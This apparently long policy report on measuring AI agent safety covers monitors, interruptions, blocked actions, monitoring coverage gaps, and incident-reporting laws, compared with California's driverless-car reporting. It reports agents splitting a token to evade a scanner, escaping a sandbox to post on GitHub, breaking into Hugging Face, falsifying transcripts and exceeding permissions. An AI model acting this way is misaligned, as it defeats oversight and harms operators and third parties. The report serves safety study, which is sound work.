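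Automated checks also need to be tested with planted cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Because Apollo withheld some attacks, tuning the check to known examples could not explain the whole improvement.

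### Interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions increased too, from 5 percent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

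Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions within a few months may differ from casual users in other ways, and they probably take on harder tasks.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Anthropic interprets this fall as a sign that Claude needed less help, and the higher rate among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be correct, but the intervention rate can't serve as a warning if both a rise and a fall are treated as reassuring.

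Anthropic also measured Claude's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks, which doubled over the same period. This supports the view that the agent improved, but it doesn't show whether people would still have noticed a dangerous action. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how reliance on a system can grow faster than the evidence justifies, because a long run of good results builds trust and serious failures are too rare to correct it. They call this gap "calibration debt".

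Most interruptions have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). In another 7 percent, users had received enough help to continue by themselves. A safety team would have to identify the interruptions that stopped something harmful, which may be a small share.

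A product change can affect the number of interruptions more than any change in behavior. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, because the software no longer pauses to ask. Without knowing this, someone comparing figures from before and after August 2026 might conclude that users had stopped paying attention or that the agent had become nine times as reliable.

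An operator could measure a user's attention directly by planting a visible mistake, such as having the agent start editing the wrong project, and timing how long the user takes to stop it. The time a drilling crew takes to notice a kick is a similar measure.

### Blocked actions and checks that users switch off

At the payroll software company Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions from mid-May to August 2026. Anthropic describes this as evidence that auto mode's check is useful. It could also mean that the agent often tries things it shouldn't, or that the check often blocks harmless actions. Gusto could find out which by having an engineer review a random sample of the blocks.

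The number of blocks also depends on what happens after the first one. In Claude Code, the agent can look for another way to proceed, and the software returns to manual approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter the company built for its internal tests, which stops the task the first time an agent tries to break out. The same persistent agent could produce 20 blocks in Claude Code but only one under this filter.

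A single blocked action with no further blocks may be the worst result, because the model may have found a way around the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so that the scanner would not detect it. The count of blocked actions would have been the same if the model had given up.

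OpenAI now uses a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. To test it, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, though OpenAI gives no figure, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out before it could run. Its severity rating would probably be higher if it were based on what the command could have done.

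Anthropic also compared harm in manual approval and auto mode sessions by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged auto mode sessions.

This doesn't necessarily mean that auto mode is safer, because the rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions in every 10,000 would contain serious harm. Manual sessions may also contain more of the dangerous work, because users choose their mode and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Assigning the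 mode at random would avoid this bias.

Approval statistics omit actions that an agent takes without asking, and many users allow such actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run any code. The percentages don't distinguish between bypassing the checks on an isolated machine, where there is nothing to damage, and doing so on a live server, which is far more dangerous.

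### What agents can reach

The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions, so an operator can look for permissions it has but doesn't need. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, the billing records would have been readable and everyone might have been satisfied, but the extra permissions would have stayed in place until somebody compared them with what the task required.

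A broader measure tracks which tools people give to agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available tools. Developers created them between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to other software. Over that period, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. Tools that only read or analyze data made up most of the rest.

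These figures measure exposure, like the number of cars on the road. More agents can now do damage, but the study doesn't show how often they do. It counts downloads, not use, and has download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 software packages that contain the tools. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine may download the same tool again, while a company that keeps its own copy may never appear in the data. Stein found that software tools made up about 90 percent of downloads. But software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent of the tool use that Anthropic sampled from its business customers, so downloads probably overstate how much of agents' work is programming.

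Tool counts can still give early warning of new kinds of exposure. An unofficial tool that connects agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one and eight months before OpenAI did. A financial regulator could likewise watch for tools that let agents move money, and Stein ran a trial of this with the UK's financial authorities.

Anthropic's sample contained 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool). Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. About 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement, which Anthropic considers an upper limit because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common in complex work, falling from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex.

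Anthropic also couldn't tell whether a call was real or part of a test, or whether someone reviewed the result later in the customer's own system. An operator that runs the whole system can see both, so it would have a better basis for estimating a failure rate than the model's developer, though from far fewer agents.

### What the monitors don't read

A monitor can count only the incidents in the traffic it reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security researcher's commentary, lists how much of its internal traffic Anthropic checks. One monitor reads all the output with extended reasoning from common agent setups. Another reads 25 percent of the more consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other traffic that involves tools, and 0.02 percent of everything else. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic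 to raise its estimate of risk all occurred in the traffic with 0.2 percent coverage. If a run contains ten suspicious exchanges, a monitor that samples at random at that rate has about a 2 percent chance of reading at least one of them.

About 50 runs a week reach human reviewers. If that is all they can handle, the number will stay near 50 whether agents misbehave more often or less often.

One serious failure at Anthropic happened where there was no monitoring. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

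A count of flagged conversations may also be zero because the monitoring is not working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting disabled Anthropic's biological weapons filters on the platforms where outside contractors evaluate its models. The setting also disabled the log of what the filters would have flagged, so 133 million exchanges produced no flags. When Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, a model marked 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from its own teams or from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. The count of zero was therefore not far wrong, but nobody had a reason to trust it during those 11 months. A company could guard against this by regularly sending a harmless test message that the filter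 should flag, and investigating if no flag appears.

An operator learns little more from a large number of alerts, because the number depends mostly on how broad the filter is. In the scan of 481 million transcripts that turned up only four incidents, Anthropic's first pass flagged 9.2 million for a second look, or 2.3 million for each incident.

METR is more optimistic about monitoring. None of the agents in its catalog of incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it. This is good evidence that wider monitoring would help, but weaker evidence that agents can't evade monitors, since an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to appear in the catalog.

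### Detection times, rollbacks and overdue fixes

As with the Hugging Face break-in, detection times depend on the starting point used. Early in 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get access to Anthropic models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outsider's tip, but the access had been open for several weeks. Counting from the tip measures how quickly staff respond, so measuring how well the company detects intruders requires counting from when the access began.

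Average detection times leave out failures that nobody has found yet, which are often the ones that take longest to find. A company that searches old records and finds an incident from seven months ago will report a longer average, even though its detection has improved. Planting failures deliberately avoids this problem because the company knows when each one began and how many remain undetected.

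A rollback restores a system to its earlier state, but it can't always undo the damage. During an OpenAI test, a model told to share its results only on the company's Slack found a way out of its restricted environment and posted them to a public project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the model's method, and a series of later record-setting entries cited it. Counting the closure as a successful rollback would be misleading. The number of rollbacks may also rise because a company has made them easier, and that increase may be a good sign.

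Anthropic's monitoring system is a small example of how overdue fixes could be tracked. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. A count of the unfixed weaknesses, weighted by how much each would let an agent hide, would be a reasonable activity measure, provided someone repeated the attacks on the weaknesses that Anthropic had marked as fixed.

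### California's disengagement reports

The public record of such counts is much longer for driverless cars. Since 2014, California has required companies that test them to report every year how far the cars drove and how often they "disengaged", which happens when the car's technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take control. A disengagement corresponds to a user interrupting an agent.

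California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns against using disengagement reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The main problem is that someone has to judge whether safety required the driver to take over.

Suppose a car makes 100 mistakes in 100,000 miles, and ten of them would cause a crash if nobody intervened. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts will report about 100 disengagements. If it tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, it will report about ten. The second policy makes the car look ten times better, but it also makes the testing more dangerous.

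Companies can also choose easier roads. A car that drives on wide suburban streets will need less help than the same car in downtown San Francisco. The reports leave out tests on private roads, in simulations and in other states, so a company can practice the hardest maneuvers there.

The disengagement reports also missed a growing share of the driving, because they covered only cars with testing permits. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, the largest operator, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. California lets companies charge passengers only under a deployment permit, which didn't require disengagement reports, so the reports probably left out much of Waymo's passenger service.

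Some failures also did not fit the definition well. In 2023, San Francisco officials complained about driverless cars that stopped in traffic for minutes to hours. They thought emergency calls captured only a fraction of these stops, because many happened late at night when few people were around to notice. The DMV heard about such cases only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

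### Measures with thresholds

In April 2026 California dropped disengagement reports and adopted several narrower measures:

| Measure | What companies report | Which driving it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Immobilizations** | A car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until a person drives or retrieves it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| **System failures** | A malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
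| **Hard braking** | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, and brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| **Crashes** | Details in the federal format | Testing and deployment |
| **Distance** | Miles traveled | Testing and deployment |

Companies have much less discretion over most of these indicators. Instruments can record hard braking, and it is hard to dismiss a car that blocks a street for 20 minutes. Immobilization reports must also state whether several cars from the same company stopped at once, as Waymo's did during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. This helps regulators distinguish 50 separate failures from one software fault that stops 50 cars.

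Outsiders can still raise the count. In 2023, activists immobilized cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The term "system failure" also leaves room for judgment, because a company has to decide when the car's performance is bad enough to qualify as one.

A company could game a fixed threshold for hard braking by programming its cars to brake at 4.9 meters per second squared, just below the cutoff. This might make the cars safer by giving following drivers more time to react, or it might make them hit things in front of them. Comparing rear-end and frontal collisions would help to show which had happened. The company could also do more of its testing on streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where hard braking doesn't count.

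### Crashes and hard braking

Crashes are the outcome that matters, but serious ones are still rare. Since 2021, companies have reported more than 2,000 crashes to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. Of these, 218 involved injuries, seven of them serious, and two people died. With only seven serious injuries, differences between companies would mostly reflect luck and how far each company drove. The 927 crashes reported in the latest 12 months can't show whether the cars are getting better or worse unless the number of miles driven is also known.

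Even Waymo's mileage is weak evidence about deaths. US drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same risk would have about an even chance of driving 61.5 million miles without a death. California's new rule requires most cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before they can operate without one. That distance is even weaker evidence about serious crashes. A car with no crashes over that distance could still have a true rate of about one every 17,000 miles, by the same calculation as for a clean safety test.

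By Hopkins's rule, a regulator should therefore track an earlier, more frequent event, and there is some reason to choose hard braking. A study cited by the California State Assembly found that 58 percent of the driverless car crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. Braking hard for no good reason makes such collisions more likely. NHTSA investigated the driverless taxi company Cruise after complaints about inappropriate hard braking and several rear-end collisions. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise had changed its software in a recall.

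This links hard braking to crashes in one company's cars, but it doesn't show that fleets with more hard braking have more crashes later. A hard stop may also prevent a crash, as when a child runs into the road. California asks companies to report what kind of object the car's software identified as the reason for braking, which should help to separate justified stops from mistakes. But the software may have identified the object wrongly, so someone would need to check a sample of reports against the video.

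Cruise's history also shows why a regulator needs access to the original recording. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging began. Disengagement figures could not have shown the dragging, and a crash count would have recorded only a single collision.

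To test whether hard braking predicts crashes, researchers would need to measure hard braking and then crashes in the same cars, and compare cars on similar roads. California's new reports could supply some of this data, but they will again omit most of the largest fleet's paid service, because companies don't have to report hard braking by cars operating under a deployment permit.

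## What laws, audits and company commitments make developers count

Developers are likely to put most of their effort into the counts that a law, a customer or a published ranking rewards, so the wording of the rules is evidence of what they will measure. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report hard braking to the state. But when hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI, a state official said the event was below the threshold at which OpenAI had to report it.

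### What the rules ask for

California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

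*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition of an incident. An earlier version of the act covered only events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage.

The EU's AI Act gives providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The EU has postponed most of its other requirements for these systems to December 2027 or later. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate channel for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This channel matters more than the first for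 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details.

Three US federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the administration's term for AI, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near-miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Companies had asked for definitions like these. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm.

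The White House has its own voluntary agreement with developers, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

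| Rule | What developers report or do | Harm threshold | Near misses? | Who verifies | Hopkins's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | Serious incidents | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | No | The AI Office receives reports on general-purpose models, but nobody has to investigate independently | None, because it counts accidents |
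| **SB 53: incidents** | Critical safety incidents | Death or injury, a catastrophe, or deception that raises the risk of one | Only some deception | No routine check | Accidents, and a little of C |
| **SB 53: documents** | Risk plans, assessments and summaries | None | No | No routine check | A |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Critical safety incidents, safety protocols | Same as California's | Only some deception | A new state office | Accidents, A, and a little of C |
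| **October 2026 US guidance** | Control incidents and near misses, drills, attacks on the company's own controls | None | Yes | Nobody has to, though it recommends outside auditors | C, B and A |
| **White House accord** | Safety team formed, auditor hired | None | Not in the deadlines announced | Auditors hired by the companies | A |

The state and EU laws mostly require developers to count harm or paperwork. Only the voluntary guidance recommends that companies count failures in use, the type Hopkins considers most informative.

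### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and it is easy to see why the first three didn't apply:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
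- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

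The fourth is less clear. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, and the agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed that test to elicit hacking of practice targets, not deception of OpenAI. A regulator who read the law's phrase "this behavior" narrowly could have decided that the exclusion didn't apply, but would still have had to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

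The gap was partly deliberate. When lawmakers amended SB 53 to reduce opposition, they limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A high threshold makes some sense for an emergency office, which needs to hear about disasters and can do little about a network scan. The office's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

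The law is nearly useless as a source of safety indicators, though, because it mostly makes developers count accidents, while Hopkins's rule would have them count earlier events. Under the US guidance, OpenAI would have had several events to count before the break-in, starting with the agents' unauthorized use of the internet in May.

From January 2027, California will publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents its emergency office has reviewed. Mission Local reports that the incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta were also not covered by the law. If companies reported nothing else, the first summary could show no incidents for 2026, and readers might conclude that the year was safe.

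### GovAI's criticism and its proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of that summer's incidents from researchers, the companies, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

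GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations. The table lists each one with a 2026 event that supports it and a way a company might satisfy it without becoming safer.

| GovAI's recommendation | Event that supports it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Report near misses** | OpenAI's staff traced a network scan to its agents two weeks before the break-in | Staff classify near misses as routine faults |
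| **Cover training, testing and internal use** | The break-in happened during a test | A contractor runs the risky tests |
| **Require independent investigations** | OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation | The company chooses a friendly investigator |
| **Make agents easier to trace to their developer** | Outsiders found traces of agents on public websites and had to infer who ran them | Agents act through stolen accounts |
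| **Specify what data to keep** | In August, Anthropic found an incident from January | The logs leave out the agent's reasoning |
| **Pilot legal protection for early reports** | A candid report can become evidence in a lawsuit | A company reports early to escape blame for carelessness |
| **Require plans for fixes, and check them** | Anthropic's agents filed 19 more visa forms after the first | Staff close fixes on paper |

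The third recommendation would probably add the most. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report covers the agents' reasoning in detail but includes little about OpenAI's managers. Investigators at Texas City had no such limits, so they could learn that executives had relied on the injury rate in deciding not to intervene.

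The retention rule also needs to cover a long period. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may end before anyone recognizes a slow attack.

OpenAI now supports part of this program. In August 2026 it asked California's lawmakers to extend SB 53 to models still in training and testing, according to the AI blogger Goryachev. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed.

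### The case against wider reporting

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's narrow approach, arguing that disclosure and incident reporting leave companies room to experiment and that rules should respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. This is a reasonable objection to dictating how developers build their models, but a weaker one to reporting near misses. Near misses have already happened, so anyone who wants rules based on demonstrated risks should want to know about them.

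A more practical worry is the cost of reporting the same incident under several sets of rules. AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultant's account of discussions among US utilities and regulators, describes how a utility may have to report one cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. AI developers could end up in the same position, although New York copied California's definition and SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict. Few companies train models large enough for these laws to cover, and those that do can afford a reporting team.

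Wider reporting could also send regulators more trivial reports than they can review. If every blocked action counted as a near miss, a company with a million agent sessions a month and the same rate of blocks as Gusto would have to report about 100,000 of them. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies already struggle to review the alerts from their own monitors.

The oil industry's standard, RP 754, sorts events into tiers, and AI regulators could do the same. Developers would report the most serious near misses individually and send only counts of the rest, along with the number of runs in which each failure could have occurred. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly separates formal reports to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information. Tiers require an agreed severity scale, which the October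 guidance leaves for future work.

The strongest objections concern incentives. A good incident report describes what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards were inadequate. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times). Other companies may conclude that OpenAI would have been better off publishing less, although Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

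SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but the attorney general can still read them. To address this, GovAI proposes piloting legal protection for candid, early reports. This would be easiest to justify for near misses, where nobody has a loss to recover. For events that hurt people, it could protect a careless company from its victims' legal claims.

Reporting duties may discourage companies from looking for incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't search its records may never have to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law also gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Counting from discovery can also hide delays. By Hoefer's account, an Anthropic model sent police a false homicide tip in July, Anthropic detected it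 in late September, and the police heard about the mistake in early October. In a case like that, a company could meet a 15-day deadline even though the false tip had been with the police for more than two months.

Regulators could require developers to look for incidents by setting a minimum share of agent activity that they must monitor. They could also require developers to measure time from when an incident happened, as well as from when it was discovered. A company would then gain nothing by leaving its records unread. But automated monitors won't be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3 percent of incidents were reported by people rather than monitors.

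More incident reports also create a security risk. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted experts who worried that the reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the system that stores them. That is a good reason to limit who can read the details, but regulators could still publish the totals.

### Documents that are easy to produce

Compliance theater is most likely where a rule requires a document and nobody checks the practices it describes. SB 53's publication duties fit this description fairly well. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

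SB 53 requires companies to follow their own published plans and forbids materially misleading statements about them. This also makes a vague plan legally safer than a specific one, because a company can hardly violate a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Amendments to the bill cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the strictest duties begin, so the law may put little pressure on companies either to follow their plans or to keep them vague.

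KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. Competition could explain these changes even if the law had no effect.

Other common counts have the same weakness. A developer can run 500 evaluations without deciding which result would delay a release, and every employee can complete a safety course without learning when to stop a test. The White House accord could produce six safety teams and six auditors by the end of the year, but these totals wouldn't show whether any team had the authority to halt a project.

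Some of these activities are still worth requiring. A company that has no safety team is unlikely to investigate its near misses, and employees can hold their managers to a published plan. But counting these activities doesn't show that risk has fallen. To find out whether training works, a company could run a drill in which agents appear to scan its internal network, and see whether the on-call staff stop the test. The October guidance recommends drills, but the share in which staff stopped the test would be much more informative than the number held.

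### An index of 24 countries

Indexes combine many such items. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China, assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. It scores six areas with 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31, 2026. It finds that most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical safety, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

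This pattern could mean that governments are acting for show, because creating an office or publishing a strategy is much easier than verifying what a developer does. It could also reflect real progress, since a country needs an institution before that institution can check anything. Telling the two apart would require index data on the same countries over several years.

The more basic problem is that the index records whether arrangements exist, not how well they work. A reporting law earns credit for existing. California had one throughout the summer of 2026, but it did not cover the year's best-known incident. An assessor who read only public documents could still mark incident reporting as present there. A better indicator would be the share of publicly known incidents that had been reported to a country's reporting system. Outsiders could check that figure, and a government couldn't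 improve it by publishing another strategy.

Nobody has tested whether countries with higher scores have fewer serious agent failures. A simple comparison would be misleading, for the same reason that injury rates were misleading in the study of chemical plants. The countries with the most advanced developers probably have both more rules and more incidents, so higher scores might be associated with more failures.

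The report cautions against treating its results as a ranking or judgment of any country. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI, though the report's call for stronger verification doesn't seem especially convenient for them.

### A test result that stopped a release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

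This is better evidence that a measure works than any number of completed evaluations, because the result left OpenAI without a flagship product for several weeks. Companies rarely accept a loss that large for the sake of appearances. The test also covered behavior close to the failures that matter, since agents that exceeded their authorized tasks had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

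The delay has other possible explanations. The model may have had commercial weaknesses that made the delay less expensive than it looked, and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's ranking. This is encouraging, but without a score for GPT-6.1 on the same test, we can't tell how much the delay helped.

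A bad measure can also change decisions, as BP's injury rate did. OpenAI's tests differ because a bad result stopped something dangerous, whereas BP's executives took a good result as a reason to do nothing. A regulator could therefore ask each developer to list the releases, tests and deployments it delayed or stopped in the past year, with the result that led to each decision. An empty list wouldn't prove that the tests were just for show, because the developer's models may have passed fairly, but several years of empty lists would be a reason to examine where the developer had set its pass mark.

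Companies could game this list too, by citing safety as the reason for delaying a product that was late anyway. Writing down the pass mark before running the test would help. The October guidance suggests something similar for incidents, with a written policy that sets the company's response to defined scenarios in advance. It also recommends that executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

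### What is known about audits

California has twice considered requiring audits of AI developers. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, and lawmakers removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 when they narrowed SB 53. Matias and Zhang list regular audits among the duties in New York's law, but they link to a 2025 version of the bill that legislators later amended. So most outside scrutiny still happens because a developer invites it.

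Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. The two kinds of auditor probably suit different questions. METR found the false belief that drove the Hugging Face attack by studying the agents' reasoning, and few security firms have experience with that kind of work. A security firm might have been better at judging why OpenAI's network let the agents out. The limits OpenAI set would have kept either kind of auditor from saying much about the company's decisions.

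An auditor's AI assistant may miss the same problems as a developer's AI monitor built on a similar model. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October 2026 that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. METR also relied on AI agents at OpenAI. The October guidance warns companies against relying only on AI for monitoring.

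Some outside checks have found real problems. A METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and Apollo Research found attacks that got past the check in Claude Code. But nobody seems to have measured how much such audits miss, or compared developers' audit results with their later incidents. AI has no figure comparable to the error rate from spot checks of English hospital trusts, which gave the government a rough idea of how far to rely on the trusts that nobody had checked.

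A regulator could measure how reliably an auditor finds faults by planting some. It could arrange with a developer's senior managers to leave a known gap in a test environment, such as an unapproved route to the internet, and see whether the auditor reports it. If an auditor finds nine out of ten planted gaps, a clean report from that auditor is evidence that the developer has few such gaps. Having a second auditor repeat a sample of the work would also help, provided the regulator chose both auditors.

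There is also little evidence that AI companies' safety documents are theater. At Texas City, an audit compared the record of operators' appraisals with what had taken place, but no outsider has published a comparison like that for an AI developer's safety plan. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee responsible for SB 53, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Checking whether employees had carried out 20 commitments from a published plan would require access to internal records.

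## Choosing indicators for one agent deployment: a worked example

A company that runs AI agents can see all its own records, so it can start testing its barriers without waiting for a regulator or an auditor. HSE still offers its 2006 guide, HSG254, as a free download, and considers the method suitable for organizations outside the chemical industry. The method has six steps:

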